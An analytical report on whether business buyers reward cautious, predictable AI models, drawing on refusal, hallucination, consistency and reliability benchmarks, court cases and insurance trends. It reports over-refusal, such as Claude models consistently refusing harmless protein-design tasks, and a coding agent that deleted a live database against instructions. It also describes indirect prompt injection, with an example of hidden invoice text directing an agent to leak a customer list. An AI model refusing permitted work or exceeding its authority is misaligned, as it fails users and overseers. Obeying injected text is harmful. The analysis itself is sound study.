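# Whether enterprise buyers reward cautious and predictable AI models

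## The claim, the market and the argument to be tested

Enterprise buyers are organisations that buy artificial intelligence (AI) for their staff or build it into their products. Some developers and commentators claim that these buyers, especially banks, hospitals and others in regulated industries, prefer cautious and predictable AI models. A cautious model readily refuses, asks first or hands the task to a person when acting could be harmful or wrong. A predictable model behaves the same way when given similar inputs. If the claim is right, a developer can make its models safer without losing business customers, and may even gain some. The usual example is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its founders left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, partly because they thought it put commercial products ahead of safety. Kahn (2025) reported in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* that Anthropic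 had passed OpenAI on some measures of business use by late 2025.

Whether buyers reward caution matters because competition affects how much developers spend on safety. If buyers pay for caution, a developer that cuts corners loses money, and competition helps keep standards up. If they don't, each developer has to choose between safety and market share, and the public depends on regulators, courts or the developers' own scruples. In a middle case, buyers gladly pay for safeguards that protect them but resent those that protect others.

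### The older expectation

The safety cost is the sales, speed or usefulness that a developer gives up by making its model or its conduct safer. Writers on AI governance long expected this cost to be greater than zero. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield analysed the economics in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), when all three were at OpenAI. They defined responsible development as keeping the risk of harm to users and society acceptably low, which includes testing a system before release, delaying or withholding it if necessary, and abandoning projects that cannot be made safe enough. They warned that a company might never recover the money it spent on this, either through sales or by avoiding lawsuits.

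Caution requires spending on data, testing and research. It can also limit a product's performance, as when a speed cap makes a self-driving car safer but slower. A company can also forgo revenue altogether by declining to build a product, such as a facial recognition system that would threaten civil liberties. Releasing a product later puts the company at a further disadvantage wherever the first to market can lock in customers or scarce talent.

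Competition then makes things worse. A profit-seeking company puts money into safety until the next dollar would earn more elsewhere, such as in faster development. When the biggest prize goes to whoever finishes first, spending on speed earns more, so the company spends less on safety. This improves its expected place in the race and worsens its rivals', which gives them a reason to cut their own safety work. If they all do it, their relative positions stay roughly the same, but their systems are riskier. Askell and colleagues thought this race to the bottom could continue until winning was barely worth it. OpenAI, summarising the argument for a wider audience, added that many developers would rather release safe systems but think that doing so would risk letting a rival reach the market first.

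Askell raised an objection in *Having our cake and eating it too*, a Berkman Klein Center talk at Harvard. If competition makes companies cut corners, why don't we see more of this in other private markets? Drug companies also gain from being early, but they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. The answer in the 2019 paper is that in established industries, regulation, liability law and the market make companies bear the cost of their own safety failures.

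The market can do its share of that work only if several conditions hold at once. The company and its buyers have to know how safe the product is, though buyers may learn this either before release or by seeing what goes wrong afterwards. Buyers also have to prefer the safer product enough to refuse the unsafe one or pay less for it. And the company has to expect to deal with the same customers and regulators for long enough that its reputation is worth protecting. Even then, the market addresses only harm that has consequences for the seller. The paper's example is a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a possible brake fault that endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' buyers.

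Askell and colleagues doubted that AI met these conditions. Buyers cannot inspect a neural network for safety any more than airline passengers can inspect aviation software, and even developers have trouble measuring the risks. Much of the harm would fall on outsiders, such as defendants rated by a court's biased risk-scoring software. There was also little AI-specific law to address these problems.

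Their analysis leaves room for the newer claim in two ways. They described it as a study of the more pessimistic scenarios, in which moving first brings at least a moderate advantage, and they conceded that latecomers often do better. They also reasoned about buyers on average, counting individuals, companies and public institutions together. A bank that can test a model for three months before signing can judge it much better than a student choosing an app. So someone can say that businesses reward caution without rejecting the 2019 argument, by claiming only that its conditions for a working market hold in one market segment, meaning a group of buyers with similar needs and risks.

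### The claim that safety sells

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made an early and fairly modest version of the claim in 2024 at an Amazon conference in Washington, as the trade publication CIO Dive reported. He said the company worked hard to make its models safe, secure, reliable and less prone to hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact), and added that "we don't see that as being in conflict with having the best model." The evidence available at the time was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released days earlier. It ranked second, just behind OpenAI's GPT-4o, on a public leaderboard of chatbots based on users' votes, and it beat leading rivals on several measures in Anthropic's own published tests.

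That is decent evidence that one company can both do safety work and build a strong model. It doesn't show how good the model would have been if the people and computing power had gone elsewhere (about 8% of the staff worked directly on security, by Amodei's count), and it isn't evidence either way on whether anybody bought Claude because of the safety work. Amodei was also there to win enterprise and public sector customers.

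By December 2025 the claim had become stronger. Amodei told Kahn of "synergies" between safety research and what enterprises want. He also argued that selling to businesses gives a developer better incentives than selling to consumers, where revenue tends to come from advertising and so depends on holding people's attention. Kahn went further and called safety a persuasive selling point. An absence of conflict would mean that safety costs a developer about nothing, whereas a selling point could make that cost negative.

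In these statements, "safety" refers to several different things. Kahn's examples of what Claude's guardrails prevent are bioweapon instructions, leaks of company secrets and hate speech. A leak hurts the firm that deployed the model and hate speech embarrasses it, while bioweapon instructions mostly endanger people outside it. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, said the appeal to customers was largely that the model does what they ask. A developer with no interest in public safety could compete on that.

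Anthropic's willingness to spend on safety does not show that safety pays either. The company is a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says this legal form obliges it to "balance" its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated public purpose. (An S-1 is the prospectus a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares; this one became public on 26 October 2026.) A company with that charter might knowingly accept a financial cost for safety. The claim therefore has to be tested against what buyers do, which requires knowing who they are.

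### How models are sold, and who chooses

In the consumer market, the same person chooses an app, uses it, and either pays a monthly subscription or gets it free. That person is also the one annoyed by a needless refusal. Some developers also earn money from advertising, but according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, Anthropic has never sold an ad and its prospectus gives no sign that it will.

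A workplace seat is a subscription that an employer buys for a member of staff. Management chooses the model, and the employees who use it may have had no say. Deloitte and Cognizant, two large professional services firms, have each adopted Claude across the whole company. Personal taste still influences these decisions, however. Amodei told CIO Dive that one of the main reasons Anthropic keeps a consumer product is that enterprise decision-makers like to play with it first.

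Companies also buy access to models through an API, the interface through which their software calls a model, usually at a price per token (a piece of text about the size of a short word). Product and engineering teams choose the model, often one task at a time. The design software firm Figma built many of its early AI features on OpenAI's models, then picked Claude for a tool that turns typed instructions into working apps because Claude wrote better code. It still uses OpenAI and Google for other features. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, moved parts of its office assistant to Claude after finding that Claude handled spreadsheets and presentations better. In cases like these, the firm chooses for customers who may never learn which model they are using.

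Nick Johnston of the business software company Salesforce told Kahn that its clients, especially in finance and health care, had pressed it to work more closely with Anthropic because they felt Claude was more secure. Some products, such as the programming tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot, offer models from several developers and let users or their employers choose (程, 2026, *Anthropic招股书，全招了*).

The last route is resale through cloud providers such as Amazon and Google, which offer Claude to firms that already rent computing from them. A technical team still selects the model, but from the catalogue of a supplier that its employer approved long ago. Amodei said in 2024 that a customer who gets Claude through Amazon doesn't have to trust the security of a three-year-old startup. A purchase through this route may therefore reflect trust in Amazon as much as trust in Claude. Sales through Amazon's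 and Google's clouds made up 47% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, up from 11% in 2023, according to *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, 龙's Chinese account of Reuters' reporting on the draft prospectus. The two providers kept about 16 cents of each dollar from these sales.

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay according to use. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported that these fees brought in about $13.1 billion of the company's $16.28 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, and that many of the contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. Revenue is useful for testing the claim because a business that dislikes how a model behaves can reduce its spending within weeks. But it is an imperfect measure, since Anthropic has been moving enterprise customers onto multi-year deals with fixed minimum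 payments, and two unnamed customers each supplied 12% of its 2025 revenue. About a quarter of the total can depend on the decisions of those two firms, or on the preferences of their own users.

### The argument in five premises

Proponents rarely set the claim out step by step. Put in its strongest order, it runs like this:

1. Errors cost businesses more than they cost consumers. A person can often shrug off a chatbot's mistake, while a firm may have to pay for it. In its S-1 Anthropic warns that agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, could expose customers to legal obligations and to liabilities that insurance may not cover, as Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reported. Evidence that firms catch most errors cheaply, or pass the losses on to others, would refute the premise.

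2. Businesses therefore want careful models. This is wrong if firms that fear errors mainly respond in some other way, such as having staff check the output, and rank caution well below price and ability when they pick a model.

3. They spend accordingly. Spending that flowed to the most capable or cheapest model whatever its record of care would count decisively against this.

4. The careful developer's growth is due to its care. To refute it, one would show that Anthropic would have grown about as fast with a less cautious model, on the strength of, say, its code or its place in Amazon's catalogue.

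5. The reward extends to safeguards that burden the buyer, such as blocked topics or stored prompts, which exist to protect third parties from misuse. Business customers who left or demanded exemptions when a developer imposed one would refute it.

From these the proponent concludes that safety costs a developer little or nothing in the enterprise segment.

The premises are not equally important to the argument. Anthropic's growth is an illustration, and its cause is disputed. Kahn also wrote that Claude wins business customers largely by doing better at tasks they care about, especially coding, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributed the company's lead largely to its early focus on enterprises. If they are right, the claim loses its best example, but businesses might still value caution in general. The inference from costly errors to a demand for careful models is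 weaker than it appears, because the most capable model may also make the fewest mistakes. A bank that buys that model for its accuracy is rewarding ability rather than caution. Firms that prefer careful models must also be able to identify them before they can buy accordingly, and Askell and colleagues were most doubtful about this point.

The argument depends most on its premise about safeguards that burden the buyer. These safeguards address harm to outsiders, which the 2019 paper predicted companies would neglect even when buyers were well informed. Without that premise, the conclusion is only that firms will pay for protection against their own losses, which is much less surprising.

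The size of the reward also matters. A developer that spends an extra month testing a model might win some cautious banks but lose more software firms to a rival that launched in the meantime. Some buyers would have rewarded its care, but safety would still have a net commercial cost.

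## What "cautious", "predictable" and "reward" mean

Sales material for AI models uses "safety" to mean many different things. Anthropic's *Your partner in safer, more responsible AI*, a brochure from the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, promises businesses "fewer PR crises", less downtime and a lower chance of regulatory fines. It supports this with the company's research on deceptive models, Claude's resistance to jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's restrictions) and Anthropic's rules for when a more capable model needs stronger protections. The customers it quotes valued other things. GitLab, which makes programming tools, praised consistent and accurate code. nCino, which sells software to banks, had compared developers' trust and security policies. The delivery company DoorDash wanted a model that could limit hallucinations and detect abusive language.

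A model can have one of these properties without the others, and a buyer may value some of them but resent others. It is therefore too vague to say that businesses reward safety without specifying which property they reward.

### Refusing, declining and avoiding embarrassment

A model refuses when it withholds help because the help could do harm. Testers need to measure both how often it refuses harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones, which researchers call over-refusal, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the first measure.

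*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measured both for 19 models, using 141 requests for help with protein design. The requests came in sets of three, which described the same kind of task for a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and one from a tightly controlled organism or toxin. A model's refusal rate for the most dangerous proteins minus its rate for the harmless ones shows how well it separates them. A score of 1 means it refused every request involving the most dangerous proteins and none involving the harmless ones, and 0 means it refused both at the same rate.

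| Model | Refusals, harmless proteins | Refusals, most dangerous proteins | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 76.6% | 100.0% | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 |
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.01 |

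Kimi K2.6 is the most cautious of these models if caution is measured only by refusals, but it barely distinguished dangerous requests from harmless ones. Grok 4.20 refused far less and distinguished them best. The score is imperfect because even the requests about the most dangerous proteins had a legitimate research purpose, so refusing them was not clearly right. The researchers also work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and began the study because models had refused their own routine tasks.

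All four Claude models in the test refused all three requests to make a harmless protein more stable, on every attempt. The sample is small, but these refusals were clearly both consistent and needless. A laboratory could predict them perfectly and still get no useful answer. In an automated workflow, one such refusal stops every later step.

Some refusals may come from a filter around the model. Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals cited safety policy, which Weidener and colleagues took as a sign of filtering with a few stock replies. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations working in those fields have to apply for Mythos. A buyer's experience can therefore change a good deal when only the safeguards change.

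A model can refuse more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. But in its own tests of cyber-related coding, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor and also refused more harmless ones.

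Declining to answer when unsure guards against a different danger, wrong answers. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tests for this with factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, which also include those it answered partially or not at all. In the firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%. Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model, with 68% of its answers correct.

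The firm also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining. Fable 5.1 scored 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly. A buyer that picked Fable 5.1 for its accuracy would get more right answers but also more than four times as many wrong ones. Whether that is the better choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer does the buyer compared with no answer. The test, introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), measures what models can recall without search tools, so a product that can look things up may do better.

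A model can also have a low hallucination rate because it answers very little. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in an earlier 2026 ranking of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. *Know2Guess* (2026) therefore counts useful and needless declining separately. In that test, Qwen3-8B declined every question it should have declined, but also 36% of those it should have answered. Declining can still prevent false answers. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, were right equally often, but Llama declined more and gave false answers to 30% of the questions, against Gemma's 59%. Developers have had little reason to encourage declining, because most tests give no credit for admitting ignorance and some chance of credit for a guess, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argued.

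Brand safety, the absence of output that would embarrass the company deploying the model, is harder to measure. A joke that suits a video game could embarrass a funeral insurer, so each company has to judge samples of output by its own standards. Anthropic's brochure promises fewer PR crises but gives no figure. A model can also be brand-safe and still make serious errors. A bank's assistant could be courteous in every conversation but invent an interest rate in one out of ten, and reviewers looking for offensive language would pass it.

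### Why the same request can get different answers

Language models often give different outputs for the same input, which people don't expect of software. For each next token, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, which should make the output repeatable but in practice usually doesn't.

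The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. Providers process requests from many customers together in batches, and batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. One customer's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explained in 2025. These tiny differences can change which of two tokens with almost equal scores ranks higher, and the rest of the text may then differ too.

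The lab gave one openly available model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City. When the lab changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the arithmetic, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the repeatable version took 42 seconds to do what the standard version did in 26.

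*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) still describes the problem as common in both commercial services and offline use. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that caching, in which a server reuses work it has already done on the opening of a prompt, can also change an answer, even when the server handles requests one at a time instead of in batches. The paper also cites a study in which benchmark scores moved by up to 16.6 points when only the serving software changed. If a company compares two models through different providers, some of the difference in results may therefore come from the providers.

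Businesses are rarely affected when a model's wording changes between runs, but they can be when its actions change. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer service agent with access to accounts and refunds. Given the same message, the agent might ask a question on one run, check the account on another and pass the customer to a person on a third. Making the model's arithmetic repeatable would not fully remove this variation, because databases and web pages also change between runs.

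### Accurate on average, but erratic

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, proposed measures that separate consistency from accuracy. They ran each task five times and recorded p, the share of runs that succeeded. A task's consistency is (2p − 1)², which equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The agent's score is its average consistency over all tasks.

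Two agents can each succeed 90% of the time but differ in consistency. The first always completes the same 90 tasks out of 100 and fails the other ten. Its consistency is 1, and its owner can give those ten tasks to people. The second has a 90% chance of completing each task, so its consistency is 0.64. It has only a 59% chance of completing a given task five times in a row, and its owner has to check everything. A programmer who reads each suggestion might be happy with the second agent, but a firm that lets an agent issue refunds unattended would not be.

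Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on simulated customer service and on general research tasks. Accuracy rose a lot over that time, but overall reliability rose only a little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because large models can find more ways to do the same task. Many models remained sensitive to phrasing, which matters because customers word a cancellation request in different ways.

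The leading developers had similar overall reliability, which weakens the claim that buyers choose Anthropic because it is more predictable. Claude did stand out on calibration, as its stated confidence matched its success rate unusually well. A well-calibrated model that reports 80% confidence succeeds about 80% of the time. Calibration supports caution by helping a firm decide which answers to check, but it doesn't make a model behave consistently. The evidence comes from only two benchmarks, one with just 26 usable tasks.

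### When the model itself changes

A model that behaves consistently from hour to hour may still change when its developer releases a new version. To measure stability across versions, a tester sends the same requests to the old and new versions and counts the changes in each direction. Weidener and colleagues did this with three versions of Claude Opus, trying each request five times and using the majority result. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 refused exactly the same requests. Version 4.7 refused all of those and 23 more, 21 of which concerned harmless proteins. A biotech firm that upgraded would have lost functions that worked in the earlier version.

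*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that providers may change the model behind an unchanged name, so buyers may not know that it has changed. Buyers can protect themselves by asking for a fixed version, a promise to keep it available for a set period, and notice of its retirement.

A model's caution does not protect customers from losing access to it. Claude Fable 5 had heavy safeguards, but it became unavailable for a time in June 2026, when the US government issued an export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic did not choose this, but the effect on a company that had built a product on Fable 5 would have been the same if it had. For that company, a less cautious model guaranteed to stay available for two years might have been more predictable.

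### Hostile text and the limits of authority

Agents read emails, documents and web pages, and an attacker can hide instructions in them. An agent might open an invoice and find a line telling it to send the customer list to a stranger. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and they measure resistance by the share of attacks that succeed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a paper from the security company Gray Swan AI with co-authors at Meta and elsewhere, reported a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Some attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The difference in Anthropic's favour is large, but one success in 200 attempts is still serious for a firm whose agents read thousands of outside messages.

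Agents can also exceed their authority without an attacker. Rabanser and colleagues mention a coding assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Testers measure this by writing down what the agent may do and counting the tasks on which it breaks a rule. In the simulated customer service, the rules required the agent to check customers' identities, charge and refund the right amounts, make no unauthorised changes and resist attempts to talk it out of company policy. Newer models broke the rules much less often, and the most common failure was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

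Risk depends on how severe violations are as well as how often they happen, so the researchers multiplied the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of the violations. They kept this figure out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1% would look fine in an average.

### What the developer does

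Two further properties concern the developer's conduct. The first is data handling, which covers what the developer stores, for how long, and who may read it. Buyers assess it by reading contracts and checking audits. The strictest common term is zero data retention, under which the developer stores none of the customer's prompts or outputs. The second is restraint, which covers the uses a developer forbids, the customers it refuses to give its strongest models, and its willingness to delay a release. Anthropic's vetting of Mythos customers is an example of restraint. Outsiders can assess restraint by comparing published policies, counting the days a developer holds back a finished model, and seeing who gets access.

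A developer's restraint can be sincere and still not help a particular customer. For example, a software firm gains little when a model's release is delayed to prevent biological attacks, and it may lose a month's use of a better model.

### Whom a safeguard protects

Safeguards for the buyer lower the buyer's losses, for example by reducing false answers or unauthorised actions. Safeguards for others protect third parties from misuse of the model, often to the buyer's disadvantage. One can tell them apart by asking who would be worse off without the safeguard.

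| Property | Whom it protects | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | Mostly others | Victims of an attack gain. The buyer gains if its own staff or customers might misuse the product. |
| Declining when unsure | Buyer | The firm acts on fewer false answers, and its customers benefit too. |
| Brand safety | Buyer | The firm avoids embarrassment. |
| Consistency across runs | Buyer | The firm can test a process once and rely on the result. |
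| Stability across versions | Buyer | Products keep working. |
| Resistance to hostile text | Both | The firm keeps its secrets, and attackers cannot turn its agents on outsiders. |
| Staying within authority | Both | The firm avoids unwanted actions, some of which would hurt outsiders. |
| Data handling | Either | Deleting prompts protects the firm's secrets. Storing them helps the developer catch misuse. |
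| Restraint by the developer | Mostly others | The public gains time or protection, while the buyer waits or goes without. |

Most of what businesses mean by a dependable model serves the buyer. A fraudster also wants a model that follows instructions exactly and behaves the same way every time, and that dependability doesn't help the public. Rabanser and colleagues make a related point when they warn that an agent can be consistent and well calibrated while pursuing the wrong goals.

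The two kinds of safeguard conflict most directly over data handling. A hospital wants its prompts deleted at once, but a developer may want to keep them to detect someone building a cyberattack over many conversations. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, which took effect in June 2026, the company kept prompts to its strongest models for 30 days, even for organisations with zero data retention.

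A better design can sometimes reduce the conflict. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a system that looks for misuse while storing the data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. Anthropic said it had worked on the system with more than 100 customers. It also argued that monitoring protects customers, since some of the misuse it had seen involved credentials stolen from them. This is true in some cases, but Anthropic also has an interest in making the argument, because it needs its customers to accept monitoring.

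### Four kinds of reward

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two models, one of them more careful. It could reward the careful developer in four ways.

The hospital could simply choose the careful model. If the two models are equally capable and cost the same, the hospital gives up nothing by doing so, and caution has only broken a tie. If the careful model is also more capable, caution may have played no part. The nCino executive in Anthropic's brochure praised both the company's safety policies and the performance of its latest model. Nobody can tell from a purchase like that which of the two mattered, or whether nCino would have accepted less of one to get more of the other.

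The hospital could also pay more. If it pays $10 for the careful model when an equally capable one costs $8, it values the extra caution at at least $2. The models compared must be equally capable because the most capable models often cost the most.

A third way buyers can reward a model is by staying with it longer. The hospital might keep the careful model even after a rival releases a cheaper or better one. This loyalty is hard to distinguish from inertia. A customer may also stay because it has signed a contract with minimum payments, or because switching would mean retesting every process.

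Finally, the hospital could accept a weaker product, with slower answers, lower scores on the tasks it cares about or some needless refusals, because it trusts the model to do less damage.

Only the last three require the buyer to give something up. Winning ties still earns a developer money, and in a close market it could earn a lot. But safeguards often make a model slower, less useful or later to release, so it no longer ties with its competitors. The developer then recovers the cost of the safeguards only if customers will pay more, stay despite a better offer or accept the weakness.

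A buyer that makes a real sacrifice for one kind of safeguard may not do so for another. A hospital that pays extra for fewer false answers may still refuse to pay for a filter that blocks instructions for making a pathogen, especially if the filter sometimes blocks its own researchers' work.

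## Why errors cost businesses more, above all regulated ones

The first premise of the argument is that errors cost businesses more than they cost consumers. A business may act on the same wrong answer thousands of times before anyone notices, and may then have to compensate the people it misled. The higher cost of errors makes a careful model worth buying only if the loss from a wrong answer is large compared with both the value of a right answer and the cost of having a person take over.

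### When a model should answer

Suppose a right answer is worth v to the buyer, a wrong answer costs it L, and handing the question to a person costs c. (Here c is a net cost, meaning the person's time and the customer's wait, minus whatever the person's answer is worth.) If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, answering brings the buyer pv − (1 − p)L on average, while handing over brings −c. Answering is better when

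pv − (1 − p)L > −c,

which rearranges to

p > (L − c)/(v + L).

Suppose an online bookshop's chatbot tells customers which book comes next in a series. A right answer is worth $1 to the shop, a wrong one costs it $1, and passing the question to staff costs 50 cents, so the chatbot should answer whenever it is more than 25% likely to be right. Suppose also that a bank's chatbot explains loan terms. A right answer is worth $5, a wrong one costs $500, and a handover costs $10, so this chatbot should answer only if it is more than 97% likely to be right. A model that is 80% sure should therefore answer the bookshop's customer but pass the bank's customer to a person.

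The threshold also depends on the cost of staff. If the bank had few loan experts and each handover cost $100, the threshold would fall to 79%. If a handover cost more than a wrong answer, the model should always answer.

Kalai and colleagues applied the same reasoning to tests in 2025. They proposed giving a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, and stating this scoring in the question. Answering then raises the model's expected score only if its chance of being right is above t. A threshold of 75% requires a penalty of 3 points, and one of 90% requires 9. This is the buyer's rule with v = 1 and c = 0. With no penalty the threshold is zero, as it was in nine of the ten popular tests they examined.

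A test that suited the bank would deduct about 33 points for each wrong answer. Artificial Analysis' net score deducts one, which encourages a model to guess whenever it is more than 50% sure. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) argues that the right penalty depends on the context, since inventing an elevator's capacity limit does more harm than inventing an acronym's meaning. A ranking by accuracy alone deducts nothing for wrong answers, so it suits buyers who lose nothing from them, unlike the bank.

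### A bold model and a careful one

Suppose the bookshop and the bank can each choose between two models. Given 1,000 queries, the bold model answers all of them and gets 20 wrong. The careful model answers 920, gets 5 of those wrong and hands over the other 80. The figures are invented, but they show how the same model can be worth very different amounts to different buyers.

| Per 1,000 queries | Bold model | Careful model |
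|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 980 | 915 |
| Wrong answers | 20 | 5 |
| Handed to a person | 0 | 80 |
| Net value to the bookshop | $960 | $870 |
| Net value to the bank | −$5,100 | $1,275 |

The bold model's right answers bring the bank $4,900, but its wrong answers cost $10,000. The careful model's right answers bring in less and its handovers cost $800, but its wrong answers cost only $2,500. The bank would gain by switching to the careful model even if it cost $6 more per query, but the bookshop would need a discount of 9 cents per query to accept it.

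The careful model gives 15 fewer wrong answers and 65 fewer right ones than the bold model, and makes 80 more handovers. It is the better choice when 15L is greater than 65v + 80c. With the bank's values for v and c, that means a wrong answer has to cost more than $75, and with the bookshop's, more than $7. So L has to be many times the value of a right answer for a business to prefer the careful model, but it doesn't have to be catastrophic.

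Greater ability could have the same effect as caution. If a new version of the bold model still answered everything but made only 7 errors, it would be worth $1,465 to the bank, more than the careful model.

Kalai and colleagues reported results for two real models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. Per hundred questions, o4-mini, the bolder model, gave two more right answers but 49 more wrong ones. Even the bookshop would do better with the more careful model, losing $30 per hundred questions instead of $51.50, though it would do better still using neither. The models are older and the questions are hard, but the results show that a buyer with little at stake prefers a bold model only if its guesses are often right.

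### What a mistake has cost

Businesses rarely publish what their AI mistakes cost, so the clearest figures come from court cases. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned a flight Jake Moffatt booked in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. A chatbot on the airline's website suggested passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after booking. Employees later said Air Canada did not allow this.

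Moffatt claimed $880, the difference between the two fares. Law360 reported that the tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument, which it thought in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. The tribunal held that the airline owed the chatbot's users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

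A consumer bore the loss at first, but the tribunal made the business pay for it. Errors can cost a business more than they cost any one customer, partly because the business may be liable for all its customers' losses.

Moffatt's damages were small, however, and most wrong answers never lead to a claim. L in the answering rule is the average loss per wrong answer, so if one wrong answer in a hundred led to damages like Moffatt's, they would add only about $6.50 to L. With the bank's values for v and c, damages of this size would justify the careful model only if about 12% of wrong answers led to them. Legal fees, staff time and bad publicity would also raise L, but nobody has published an average that includes them.

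Lawyers risk more because courts can penalise them for AI errors. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a US court fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over cases that an AI tool had invented. According to Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions*, two lawyers in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* had to pay about $110,000 in penalties and the other side's fees, and the court dismissed the claims. ComplexDiscovery reported a $30,000 fine from a federal appeals court in early 2026. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a case in which the court ordered a lawyer to pay more than $55,000 in fees and recommended that the Alabama State Bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise.

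With sums like these, L can be large even if courts discover few of the errors. If one invented citation in a hundred led to a $30,000 fine, the fines alone would add $300 to L. The chance of discovery may well be higher than one in a hundred, because the other side has a strong incentive to check the citations.

Court decisions about AI-invented cases have multiplied. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) counted 712 decisions worldwide in a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin. By 10 October 2026 the database had 2,184, according to the software vendor Vaquill. Its *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* counted 14 US decisions involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to that date. Decisions involving a lawyer make up well under half of the US decisions in the database. The counts don't measure an error rate,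 because more people now use AI for legal work and judges have learned to look for invented cases.

Specialist products still carry the risk. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that look up documents before answering. The tools may have improved since. But a lawyer who files an invented case is responsible for it whichever tool produced it, and the usual way to avoid a sanction is to check every citation.

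### Insurers step back

A company can normally insure against large, rare losses, so a mistake costs it little more than the premium and the uninsured part of the loss. Some insurers are now withdrawing this protection for generative AI. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. The broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation.

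The exclusions are optional, as Jones Day (2026) pointed out, and other policies may still pay for some AI losses. A cyber policy might cover a privacy breach, for example. But insurers are increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). The law firm Fenwick found that when insurers address AI explicitly, they exclude it more often than they cover it.

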